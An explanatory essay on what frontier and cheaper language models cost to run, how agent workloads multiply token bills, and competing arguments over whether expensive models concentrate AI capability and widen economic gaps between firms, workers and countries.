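# Do expensive frontier language models concentrate AI capability and widen the economic divide?

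## How AI systems are built on language models, and what they cost to run

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, after which it can answer questions, write software or work through a legal contract. Most people know these models from chat services such as ChatGPT, but much of their use happens inside other programs, such as a company's help-desk software or an editor that corrects code. The most capable models at a given date, known as frontier models, cost many times more to use than the cheapest ones. Some observers fear that only rich firms and countries will be able to afford the best models, and that income gaps will grow as a result. Others expect falling prices and cheap substitutes to make the cost unimportant. Judging between these views requires knowing what a model costs to run and what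 the buyer gets for the money.

### A model as a part of a program

Suppose a landlord wants software that reads tenants' emails and opens a repair ticket for each complaint. A programmer writes ordinary code that fetches each email and sends the text to a language model, with an instruction to return the address, the fault and the urgency. The code then uses the model's output to file the ticket. The model is one component of a larger program, and the programmer doesn't need to train it or know how it works inside.

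A program can reach a model in two ways. One is a paid interface, usually called an API (application programming interface). The program sends its request over the internet to computers run by the model's owner or a cloud company, which charges according to use. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are available to programmers only through an API.

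The other way is to download the model. Training produces a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and some companies publish theirs. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machines, as Leung explains in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had published the weights of a newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

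Some open-weight models are too large for an ordinary computer to run. *111 posts tagged “ai-in-china”* (Willison, 2026), a running log of model releases by the software developer Simon Willison, lists the files of Kimi K3 at 1.56 terabytes and those of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 893 gigabytes. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B is small enough for a good laptop. A builder without large machines can still rent a large open-weight model by the token from a hosting company. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Willison found seven providers selling it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. An open-weight model is therefore not necessarily free or even cheap, but its users can change hosts, or buy hardware and stop paying a host.

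### What the companies charge

The companies bill by the token, a short piece of text. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a token at about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. Input tokens are everything the program sends to the model, and output tokens are everything the model writes. Output usually costs five times as much as input, because the model writes output one token at a time but can process many input tokens at once.

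The table gives list prices in US dollars per million tokens. They come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, except the price for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which comes from *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). The DeepSeek and GPT-6 Luna prices date from September 2026. Google's took effect on December 1, when a half-price promotion ended. The last column shows the cost of one job in which the model reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000.

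| Model | Kind | Input | Output | The example job | Price from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8.00 | $40.00 | $24.00 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | $8.00 | $40.00 | $24.00 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | $4.00 | $20.00 | $12.00 | Google Cloud |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | $2.00 | $10.00 | $6.00 | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | $2.00 | $10.00 | $6.00 | Willison |
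| DeepSeek V4 Pro (peak hours) | Open-weight | $1.32 | $3.96 | $3.43 | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (peak hours) | Open-weight | $0.44 | $1.32 | $1.14 | DeepSeek |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.30 | OpenAI |

Claude Fable 5.2 costs 2 × $8 for reading plus 0.2 × $40 for writing, or $24. The same work costs $6 with Kimi K3.1 Pro ($4 for reading plus $2 for writing) and $0.30 with GPT-6 Luna ($0.20 plus $0.10). Claude Fable 5.2, the most expensive model in the table, therefore costs 80 times as much as GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest, but only four times as much as Kimi. GPT-6 Luna is also a closed model, so closed models are not always expensive.

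Customers may pay more or less than the list price. Anthropic's batch service charges half price to customers who can wait for answers, and DeepSeek halves its listed rates outside peak hours. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for the fastest service on GPT-6.2 Astra, and six times from March 2027. Large customers can also negotiate volume discounts with Anthropic, so a start-up may well pay more per token than a bank.

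The example also holds the number of tokens fixed, which is unrealistic. Companies split text into tokens differently, and some models write far more than others to reach the same result, so the price per token alone is a poor guide to the cost of a task. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, it had the same list prices as Claude Fable 5, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra cost less than half as much per coding task for the same score (quoted in Willison, 2026).

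### Why an agent uses so many tokens

A short question to a chatbot might take 500 tokens to ask and 500 to answer, which costs 2.4 cents on Claude Fable 5.2. The $24 job costs as much as a thousand such questions. Jobs of that size are done by agents, systems in which a model works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading the results. An agent fixing a bug in a program might search the files, open three of them, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try again.

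Most of the expense comes from rereading. A model keeps nothing in memory between one call and the next, so at every step the program has to send the whole record again: the instructions, the files opened so far, the model's own earlier text and every tool result. If the record starts at *c* tokens and grows by *g* tokens a step, then over *n* steps the model reads

total input = *nc* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2

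The example job fits this pattern. Suppose the record starts at 12,500 tokens and grows by 15,000 at each of 16 steps, with the model writing 12,500 and a tool returning 2,500. Over the whole run the model writes 200,000 tokens, but it reads 2 million because it rereads the record at each step, even though the record never exceeds about 240,000. If the job takes 32 steps, the writing doubles but the reading rises to 7.84 million tokens, nearly four times as much. Oz describes this in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* as a bill that grows with the square of the session's length.

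Using tools adds to the record. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is 2,500 tokens and a PDF of a research paper is 125,000. An agent that opens one such paper at step 3 of 16 reads its text at each of the remaining 13 steps, which adds about 1.6 million tokens. Tool descriptions also add tokens. The descriptions for the standard set of web browser tools add about 6,600 to a request before the agent opens a page. Some tools also have their own fees, such as one cent per web search.

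Current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Google Cloud, for one, bills this text at the output rate. A model's reasoning budget is the amount of this text it may write. Developers usually control it through an effort setting, and OpenAI offers five levels for GPT-6.1 Sol, from "low" to "max". More effort tends to produce better answers on hard problems, but a model can also waste it. Willison called Qwen 3.8 27B excellent but complained that it overthinks wildly by default. Because users pay for reasoning text, the same model at the same list price can be cheap or expensive to use, depending on how much reasoning the user allows.

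Agents also fail and start over, and some manage other agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, each of which has to reread its own record.

Prompt caching can greatly reduce these costs. The companies store text that a model has already processed and charge much less when the program sends it again. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges 20 cents per million tokens for stored text instead of $8. Storing it in the first place costs a quarter more than ordinary input, and it lasts five minutes unless the developer pays extra. In the 16-step job, only 237,500 of the 2 million input tokens are new. At $10 per million, these cost about $2.38. Rereading the stored text costs 35 cents, and the output still costs $8, so the total falls from $24 to about $10.70. Output makes up three quarters of the remaining cost, so for a well-built agent the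 reasoning budget affects the cost more than rereading does. Caching also cuts the cost of the job on GPT-6 Luna from 30 cents to about 15.

Some agent sessions are smaller. In Anthropic's worked example, an hour of coding with the older Claude Opus 5 uses 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens and costs about 70 cents. One person who uses an agent may therefore spend a hundred times as much as another.

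### The cost of a finished task

A run that fails still costs money, and someone usually has to check the result to find out whether it failed. The figure that matters to a buyer is therefore the cost per finished task:

cost per finished task = (token cost of a run + cost of checking it) / probability that the run succeeds

The division accounts for retries. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, one success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, and the buyer pays for the tokens and the check on every attempt.

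Without caching, the three models' runs in the table cost $24, $6 and 30 cents. If the models succeeded 80%, 60% and 30% of the time (rates invented for illustration), the cost of checking would determine which is cheapest to use.

| Cost of checking one run | Claude Fable 5.2 (80%) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (60%) | GPT-6 Luna (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30.00 | $10.00 | $1.00 |
| $20 | $55.00 | $43.33 | $67.67 |
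| $60 | $105.00 | $110.00 | $201.00 |

When a computer can check the work for free, for example by running a program's tests, the weakest model is by far the cheapest to use. It can fail two out of three attempts and still cost a thirtieth as much as the strong model. When an engineer or a lawyer has to read every attempt, each failure wastes expensive human time, and the strong model becomes competitive. With these numbers, GPT-6 Luna is cheapest when a check costs less than $5.40, Kimi K3.1 Pro between $5.40 and $48, and Claude Fable 5.2 above $48.

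Real success rates can differ as widely as the invented ones. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, which sells at half the price. If those scores are treated as success rates and both models use as many tokens as in the example job, the tokens for one finished task cost $58 with Fable and $56 with Opus. If checking each run costs another $20, the totals rise to about $107 and $150. The comparison is rough, since the two models surely use different numbers of tokens on that test, but it shows how a model at twice the price can cost less per finished task.

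The formula's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. A model that fails because a task is beyond it will probably fail again, and then cheap retries won't help. If *p* is zero, the cost per finished task is infinite, however low the price per token. The formula also assumes that the check catches every failure, but an undetected mistake in a tax return may cost far more than the run that produced it.

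### From flat fees to billing by use

People who use chat services, rather than build programs, have usually paid a flat monthly fee. Flat fees work well when customers use a service about equally, but they work badly for agents, because one subscriber's overnight coding job can use as many tokens as a thousand questions from another subscriber. A company can respond by capping what a subscription includes or by charging for use.

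AI companies are both limiting use under subscriptions and charging by usage. Anthropic includes Claude Fable 5.2 in its subscription plans, but those plans have usage limits, and Oz points out that long agent sessions use them up for the same reason they raise API bills. OpenAI has published token rates for ChatGPT itself, at $10 for input and $50 for output on GPT-6 Pro, replacing an earlier pricing method. AI companies charge by usage from the start for agents that run on their own servers. For these, Anthropic charges its ordinary token prices plus 8 cents for each hour a session is active.

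The change has mixed effects on people with little money. Under a flat fee, light users help pay for heavy ones, and someone with a modest income can use a top model up to the cap without worrying about the bill. Billing by use lets a beginner start with a few cents, but the bill has no built-in limit, which can deter even an experienced developer. Willison wrote in July 2026 that he had been cautious about opening his model-based applications to the public because abuse by strangers could leave him with a large bill, and he asked the companies for strict spending caps. A large firm can absorb such a bill much more easily than a hobbyist can.

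### Four meanings of "concentration"

People who say that expensive models "concentrate" AI may mean that few companies make the best models, that few people can afford to build with them, that few people keep the income, or that few countries have the hardware. Any of these can be true without the others, and the people at risk are not the same in every case.

Making frontier models is the most concentrated of the four. Three American companies make all the closed models in the price table, and two Chinese companies make the open-weight ones. This concentration need not by itself create a divide among the people who use the models. Few companies make jet engines, for example, and that doesn't harm most airline passengers. Concentration becomes an economic problem if the makers can hold prices well above their costs or turn customers away.

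Token prices bear most directly on affordability, where the divide could run between large and small firms, between well-funded and poor laboratories, and between countries. Anthropic takes all payments in US dollars and publishes one list of prices, so a developer in Dakar pays the same $24 for a run as one in Zurich, though their customers can afford to pay very different amounts. This difference in affordability can widen an income gap only if the expensive model does something that a $6 run cannot and that advantage is worth money to the buyer.

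A fall in model prices could narrow the gap between large and small firms but still widen the gap between the owners of firms and their staff, depending on who keeps the income from AI. That income can go to chip makers, model companies, the firms that use the models, or those firms' customers or workers. If employers replace paid work with model calls and keep the savings, the gap between owners and employees grows, and it grows faster when the models are cheap. The same low price might instead let a freelancer take on work that once needed a whole office.

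Inference on a large model needs specialised chips in data centres, and a country that has few of them must buy the service from abroad. Its money then leaves the country, and its access depends on foreign companies and their governments. Publishing a model's weights does not remove this dependence, since a 1.56-terabyte model still needs machines to run on. Even where the machines exist, restricting where the processing happens can raise the price. Google Cloud adds 10% to the price of Gemini 4 Argon when the customer does not use its global service, and Anthropic adds the same for processing that stays in the United States.

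## The case that costly models concentrate capability

People who worry that costly models will widen income gaps tend to argue one part of the case each. Some write about the cost of an answer, others about agents or about capital. Put together, the parts make an argument with five premises:

1. On valuable work, better results come increasingly from spending more computation on each task.
2. The user pays for that computation on every task, so a user with more money gets better results.
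3. Agents can carry out whole pieces of work, so a large budget buys extra labour as well as better advice.
4. Much of this work is competitive, and one firm's better bid or legal brief costs another firm money.
5. The winners spend their gains on more AI, and their lead grows faster than falling prices can erode it.

If all five hold, people and firms that start with more money gain a growing share of AI capability and, through it, of income. This can happen even if nobody loses access. A small firm could get better AI every year and still fall behind because its larger rivals improve faster.

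### Paying for every answer

The premises about cost come from *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) by Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University. Until late 2024, companies improved their models mainly by scaling up pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Pre-training a frontier model is very expensive, but the company does it once and all its users share the benefit. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that got better at mathematics when it wrote out more reasoning before answering. This kind of improvement requires more inference, the computation a model uses to produce an answer, and somebody has to pay for that on every question.

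On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord compared pre-training to an employee's schooling and inference to the hours the employee spends on a report. Schooling improves all of the employee's later work, while extra hours improve only one report and the employer has to pay for them again on the next.

Ord's Forethought essay offers a rule of thumb for trading one against the other:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

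Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and then runs it with 10,000 times its usual inference, an increase of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, the model should perform about as well as one trained with 6 × 10²⁶ operations (Ord rounds this to 10²⁷). Using 10,000 times as much computation to answer a question should therefore improve performance about as much as using 600 times as much to train the model.

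The 0.7 is a rough midpoint, as the underlying research put the exchange rate between 0.5 and 1. Across that range, the result in this example varies a hundredfold, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations. Ord's revision of the essay that October, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), also warns that gains often level off once inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

Even so, the rule implies that a user's bill depends on how a model was improved. Under the standard recipe for pre-training, a tenfold increase in computation means a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. Each token then costs about 3.2 times as much to produce, and so does an answer of the same length. To get the same improvement from inference, the original model has to write about 27 times as many tokens (10 to the power 1/0.7), which makes each answer cost about 27 times as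 much.

Ord illustrates the social effect with Coca-Cola. Andy Warhol liked that the president and a bum on the corner drink the same Coke, and that "no amount of money can get you a better coke". For a while AI was similar, because anyone with $20 a month could use the best model in the world and a millionaire could buy nothing better. In Ord's view, that ended when OpenAI introduced a tier that cost ten times as much and allowed more inference. The comparison slightly overstates how equal access had been, since $240 a year was a significant expense for most of the world, but people who could pay it did have access to the same model.

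The argument also depends on longer reasoning being a large part of what makes newer models better. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) tested this by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which reasons before it answers, with the earlier model he assumed it was built from. The newer model scored 34 percentage points higher on a set of hard mathematics problems, but only 6 points higher when the two models wrote equally long answers. The other 28 points came from writing up to 30 times as much. Longer reasoning therefore accounted for 82% of the gain on that test, 63% on a test of advanced science and 92% on a second mathematics test.

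Those models are long out of date, the comparison covers one company, and Ord was guessing at the base model. Two researchers at Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Arden Berg, had earlier attributed only about half of the gain to longer reasoning, but even that share would be enough to make the ability to pay matter.

Ord expects longer reasoning to help most where someone can check the answer objectively, as in programming and some mathematics, and on tasks that take a person a long time. Much of that work is well paid, so a large budget helps most where the rewards are high. But a user can spend a thousand times the usual amount on one hard problem and the minimum on everything else, so a small firm can buy one excellent answer without paying that much for every task.

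Rich users may also get new AI capabilities earlier. Ord told 80,000 Hours that each step from one GPT generation to the next had taken roughly 100 times as much computation. If the capability expected two generations after GPT-4 had to come entirely from inference, each use would cost 10,000 times as much as it would with pre-training, perhaps $10,000 an hour instead of $1. More people would buy access as the price fell to $5,000, then $1,000. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether rich and well-connected people might then have such systems years before the public, and Ord thought the effect was real. He was more concerned that AI companies or governments would use extreme amounts of inference privately, without offering access at any price. He limited these claims to the next couple of years.

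### Open weights when running them is the main cost

Ord's argument is a reason to doubt that open-weight models will spread capability, which many people are counting on them to do. A company that publishes a model's weights gives away the computation that went into training it, but users have to supply the computation to run it, which Ord calls "bring your own compute". In Wiblin's example, if training takes 99% of all the computation, users have to supply only 1%, but if training takes 1%, they have to supply the other 99%.

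The Forethought essay concluded that open-weight models could become "much less valuable" to their users. The October revision says only that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce their benefits, which is easier to defend. Ord compares an open-weight model that needs a lot of inference with an equally capable one that doesn't, and users would prefer the second. But users are often choosing between an open-weight model and a closed one that also reasons at length and charges for every token. The example job in the previous section costs $24 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $6 with the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. If both models had to read and write ten times as much, choosing Kimi would save $180 instead of $18. Heavy inference reduces the share of the total cost that users save by getting the weights free, but it increases the amount they save by using a cheap host.

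Longer outputs are a bigger problem for people who want to run a model on their own machine. A computer that takes one minute to write a short answer needs an hour and forty minutes for one a hundred times as long. Ord also suggests that published weights could favour those with the most computing power, because a government or company could make a modest open-weight model far more capable by running it at great length. Anyone with that much computing power, however, could perhaps have trained their own model.

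### Room for smaller companies

Rising cost per use also weakens one reason to expect a few companies to dominate AI. In Ord's account, selling a language model has been much like selling software, where most of the money goes into development and each extra customer costs little. Such industries tend to end up with a handful of companies, because the company with the most customers can spread its development costs across more of them.

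Suppose, with invented figures, that two companies each spend $100 million training a model. One sells 100 million tasks and the other sells 10 million, so training adds $1 to the cost of each task at the larger company and $10 at the smaller one. If running a task costs 10 cents, the totals are $1.10 and $10.10, and the smaller company has little hope of competing on price. If running a task costs $10, the totals are $11 and $20, and a specialised product might make up for the smaller company's disadvantage. Ord compares a business with high running costs to a hammer maker, which spends something on design but far more on producing each hammer. A company can also spread inference over several smaller data centres, whereas a large training run works best in one place.

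More competition among model makers wouldn't necessarily spread the income. Wiblin suggested on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the profit would go to the makers of scarce chips, and Ord broadly agreed, because one company dominated the supply of the most powerful ones. It's also uncertain whether companies will keep offering more expensive tiers. A tier that costs ten times as much as the one below brings in less revenue if fewer than a tenth of customers take it, but twice as much if a fifth do.

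A high cost per use may therefore mean that more companies can sell a strong model but fewer customers can afford to run it at full strength.

### Agents as a workforce

An expensive model's answer is worth little until somebody acts on it, and people have limited time to do so. AI agents loosen that limit by acting on their behalf. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in its title as the gaps in power and outcomes that may follow from unequal access to agents and from differences in their quality and number. One of the paper's four authors, Iason Gabriel, works at Google DeepMind, which develops such systems.

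Availability is the most basic dimension. A user may have no agent because nobody offers one in their country or the law forbids it. Where agents are on sale, a user may still be unable to afford one, may not speak a language it handles well, or may not know how to direct it. Someone who can call Claude Fable 5.2 through an API still needs the software that turns the model into a working agent, and only a few providers supply good software of this kind.

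An agent's quality covers the intelligence of its underlying model, its speed and reliability, the tools it can reach, and its disposition (an aggressive agent may bargain well but treat customers badly). Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tools to matter most for inequality. Intelligence may become cheap while banks, cloud companies and software platforms still control access to tools by deciding which agents can connect to their systems.

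Sharp and colleagues consider delegation different from owning a better tool mainly because of quantity, the number of agents a user can run. A tool makes its owner's hours more productive, so an accountant with better software might do two clients' books in the time one used to take, but still has to do them. An accountant who delegates to agents can take on as much work as the token budget and the time for checking allow. Sharp and colleagues liken this to directing a workforce. They add that agents may compete directly by negotiating or bidding on their users' behalf, which researchers have begun to test in experiments.

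Billing by the token gives a freelancer and a large firm the same model at the same price, but the firm can afford more attempts at a hard problem and is therefore more likely to solve it. Suppose an agent succeeds in one attempt out of ten, at $24 an attempt. A freelancer who can afford one attempt has a 10% chance of success. A firm that pays $480 for twenty attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success, provided that the attempts are independent and someone can recognise the right answer.

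Several limited agents can also outperform a single stronger one, particularly when they use different models or tools, according to research cited by Sharp and colleagues. That helps users who can afford only cheap models. Returns may diminish sharply when the agents are all alike, because their outputs overlap, so the firm's second twenty attempts would probably add less than the 88% suggests.

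The authors don't treat a wider gap as inevitable. They expect widely available agents to help most where people now need costly experts or spare time:

- A public agent could fill in forms and claim benefits for people whom paperwork defeats.
- A shopper's agent could compare offers and flag deceptive prices.
- A start-up could run operations that once required a large staff.

Sharp and colleagues point out that ChatGPT spread quickly in poorer countries because it needs only ordinary language. Several studies of AI as a tool found that it helped less experienced workers the most. Sharp and colleagues doubt that this levelling effect will last if AI moves from tools to agents that run whole processes with little human input.

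*Agentic Inequality* is a framework and a research agenda, so it doesn't estimate the size of the gap. It says that much of the technology it discusses remains unmeasured, and it proposes some indicators, such as the use of agents by income group and the difference in test scores between free and premium agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) predicts that unequal access will compound, because agents keep doing valuable work for those who have them. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI by use, applies the framework to countries and expects gaps in access to agents to widen the divide between the Global North and South. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts the concern but leaves open whether the new inequality would be worse than existing kinds. It argues that agents could also weaken online platforms' power over their users, which would reduce one existing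 imbalance.

### Capital as an advantage

Some business writers go further and treat a large balance sheet as a competitive advantage in itself. Nilesh Jasani, founder and chief executive of the Singapore company GenInnov, argues this forcefully in Asia Times and calls the problem "token inequality". His article first appeared on GenInnov's website and refers readers to the company's earlier writing on chip shortages, so it also serves as publicity for the firm.

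Jasani puts the cost of serious work with coding agents at $4,000 per developer per month, enough for about eight of the $24 example jobs every working day. A large company barely notices the bill, so it can fail a hundred times before it finds a use for agents that works. A start-up living on its first round of investment has to choose between experimenting and surviving, and "cannot afford to fail twice". Each success adds to what the large company knows and extends its lead. Jasani also says that when chips are short, cloud companies reserve capacity for their largest customers and demand multi-year contracts from smaller ones, so a small firm may have to wait even if it can pay.

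The article's point about failure is its most persuasive, because learning to use agents well takes trial and error, and someone has to pay for the errors. The article is weaker on how long the advantage lasts. It calls the lead a "permanent structural moat" but attributes it to a chip shortage, which could end. It also gives no source for the $4,000 figure or many of its others.

Firms with little capital can also economise. Huxiu's *AI的token账单终于藏不住了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, described Claude Fable 5 as a high-end means of production when it came out in June at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. It also reported that companies were giving low-risk tasks to cheap models and valuable tasks to frontier models. Claude Fable 5.2 now costs a fifth less than Fable 5 did.

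In *AI is becoming a financial engineering business* (2026), Amit Joshi, who teaches AI and strategy at the business school IMD, applies the balance-sheet claim to the sellers of AI. He reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have put $1.1 trillion into AI infrastructure since 2023 and plan to invest another $745 billion in 2026. He argues that as models become interchangeable, the advantage goes to whoever can finance and run the data centres most cheaply.

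This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Jasani's. If models are becoming interchangeable, a small firm loses little by using a cheaper one, and it's unclear how a rival could ruin it by paying for the best model. Jasani's argument about the number of attempts would still hold, but Joshi's version mostly predicts that income will concentrate among the owners of infrastructure, which could happen even if every user had excellent AI at a low price.

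### What would have to be true

The argument depends on improvements continuing to come from computation that users pay for each time they use a model. Ord was open about this assumption, and described a scenario in which pre-training had stalled or slowed. The record up to 2025 fits that scenario fairly well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

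Later data do not fit this account. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures on how well the company's models predict its own unseen code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for the testing organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) takes the data as evidence for the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The figures cover one company and one kind of text, but they directly measure what Ord had to infer from press reports.

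If pre-training keeps improving at this rate, the two effects in Ord's analysis reverse, weakening the case for a divide among users and strengthening the case for concentration among makers. Users gain ability without paying for ever longer reasoning, although a larger model may still cost more per token. Makers again face high fixed costs, which favour a few large companies.

Costly models concentrate capability only if the extra spending also buys something that an ordinary budget can't. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* asks whether a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. If results level off at $100, a larger budget adds little. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that an agent may use more computation because it is doing a bigger job, and that its cost relative to a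 person's wage for the same job need not rise. If that ratio doesn't rise, a small firm could earn back what it spent, provided it had the cash to begin with.

The lead also has to last. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord later found signs that the hourly cost of the best agents was rising. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues in response to his work that any given level of ability soon becomes much cheaper. A firm that is a year ahead will keep its advantage only if it uses the year to win customers or collect data that its rivals can't get later.

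Even a lasting lead harms other people only where they compete with the leader. A company that can pay for fifty agents to search for weaknesses in an opponent's legal case leaves the opponent worse off. The argument is therefore much stronger for lawsuits, contract bids and product development than for most of what individuals do with AI, such as planning a holiday. Even in competitive uses, people have to win often enough with the stronger model to recover its cost.

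## The case that capability spreads, and the case that price is not the main barrier

Two groups of writers doubt that costly models will leave a lasting divide between people who can pay for them and people who can't. One group expects today's best AI to become so cheap that almost anyone can afford it (the spread view). The other thinks that much of the gap would remain even if the models were free (the barriers view). We call the previous section's argument the concentration view.

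### Cheap soon, and from several sellers

The spread view has four premises, though few writers defend all of them:

1. The fixed-capability price, the lowest cost of reaching a set score on a test, falls fast.
2. Open-weight models reach each level of ability soon after closed models do.
3. Most steps in an AI system don't need the best model.
4. Rival suppliers keep prices down.

The research group Epoch AI defended the first premise in its reply to Ord in February 2026. It accepted his point that users pay for inference on every task but disagreed about how long that inference stays expensive. Suppose the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 to run on that job. Epoch AI estimates that the cost falls fivefold to tenfold a year, so the same job would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. Ord had looked only at models that were the best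 available when they came out, so his figures didn't cover how cheap the same ability became afterwards.

Several changes lower the cost at once. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a stronger one's written reasoning, and the small model costs less to run. Better inference software and newer chips make each token cheaper, and developers can train models to reach an answer in fewer words. The economist Alex Tabarrok sums up the result as "smarter and cheaper" in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), a comment on Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), which puts the fall in price at 13-fold a year.

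Epoch AI's reply also lists reasons for doubt. Below some size, a model may not make a good general agent, however well it is distilled. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and their test scores may overstate their ability. The price of getting real work done could therefore be falling more slowly than the price of reaching a given test score.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Epoch AI inferred that no company could hold its market for long with a fixed level of ability. A company has to keep improving its models or sell something else, such as a better connection to the customer's other software. Epoch AI also took falling API prices as a sign of a more competitive market. That inference is weaker, because Epoch AI also credits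 large gains in efficiency, and even a monopolist usually cuts its price somewhat when its costs fall sharply.

Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union gives a hopeful account in *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?* (2025). In 2022 and 2023, language models seemed likely to resemble nuclear power, which is centralised, secretive and very expensive to build. Then the returns from larger pre-training runs appeared to shrink. The later stages of training cost tens of millions of dollars, which many organisations can raise, and Stanley concluded that the ability to make models was "spreading outward". He conceded that longer reasoning and larger inputs favour companies with a lot of computing power. OpenAI's figures from November 2026 weaken his main reason for optimism, because they show pre-training improving faster than before.

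### Small models for most of the steps

The best-known defence of the third premise is *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia. Nvidia sells graphics cards for personal computers as well as chips for data centres, so it would profit if people ran small models on their own machines, though it also profits from large ones. The paper says its views are the authors' own, but several of the models and programs it cites as evidence are Nvidia's.

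Belcak and colleagues define a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds quickly enough to be practical for one user's agent. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They argue mainly that an agent uses only a small part of what a large model can do. In the landlord's program from the first section, for example, the model only has to pull the same three details from every email and return them in one format. Ordinary code reads the output, so one answer in the wrong format can break the program. They would therefore rather use a small model trained to produce a single format than a general model that can produce many and occasionally uses the wrong one.

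They don't propose to replace every large model. An agent that needs open conversation or general reasoning can call a large model for those steps and small ones for the rest. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also supports this mix, with large models as a fallback for the hardest cases.

The saving can be large. The example job costs $24 on Claude Fable 5.2 and 30 cents on GPT-6 Luna. Sending 90% of the tokens to Luna would cut the bill to $2.67 ($2.40 for Fable and 27 cents for Luna), assuming Luna does its share correctly. About nine tenths of that bill would still be for the frontier model, so its price matters to anyone who needs it for the last 10% of the work.

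For builders who already run an agent on a large model, the paper gives a procedure for switching:

1. Record the agent's calls to the model, with the outputs.
2. Strip out personal and confidential data.
3. Group the calls to find tasks that recur.
4. Pick a small model for each task.
5. Fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of that task.
6. Repeat as new data come in.

Belcak and colleagues suggest 10,000 to 100,000 examples for the fine-tuning, which takes only a few hours on a graphics card. A busy help desk could collect that many in days. A landlord who gets 50 emails a week would need almost four years to reach the minimum. Small builders can still use a small model without fine-tuning it, but firms with a lot of traffic and someone who knows how to do the training get the cheapest and most reliable version first.

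One of the three objections the paper discusses is that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. Belcak and colleagues reply that fine-tuning and extra reasoning can close the gap on a particular task, and that agents break hard problems into pieces too simple for deep understanding to matter. The second point holds only if a person or model can divide the problems well, and that step may need the best model.

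The paper concedes more on cost. A central service with many customers keeps its machines busy, while a specialised small model may sit idle for most of the day, and a firm that runs its own also has to pay people to maintain it. The paper says it is still unclear whether these costs outweigh the savings. It also accepts that the industry may stay with large models because of its head start with them.

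Belcak and colleagues expect small models to bring "democratization", because more people and organisations could afford to develop them. They hope this would lead to a wider range of perspectives, less systematic bias and more competition. They give the idea one paragraph and don't discuss who would earn the income.

### Why being late has to be harmless

The argument depends on some of its four premises more than others. It requires that costs fall and that something makes sellers pass the savings on. Either competition among closed companies or open-weight models offered by many hosts could do that, so the argument could still hold if one of those two premises failed. The argument doesn't need the premise about small models in the long run, but for now those models let people build cheaply while they wait for frontier prices to fall.

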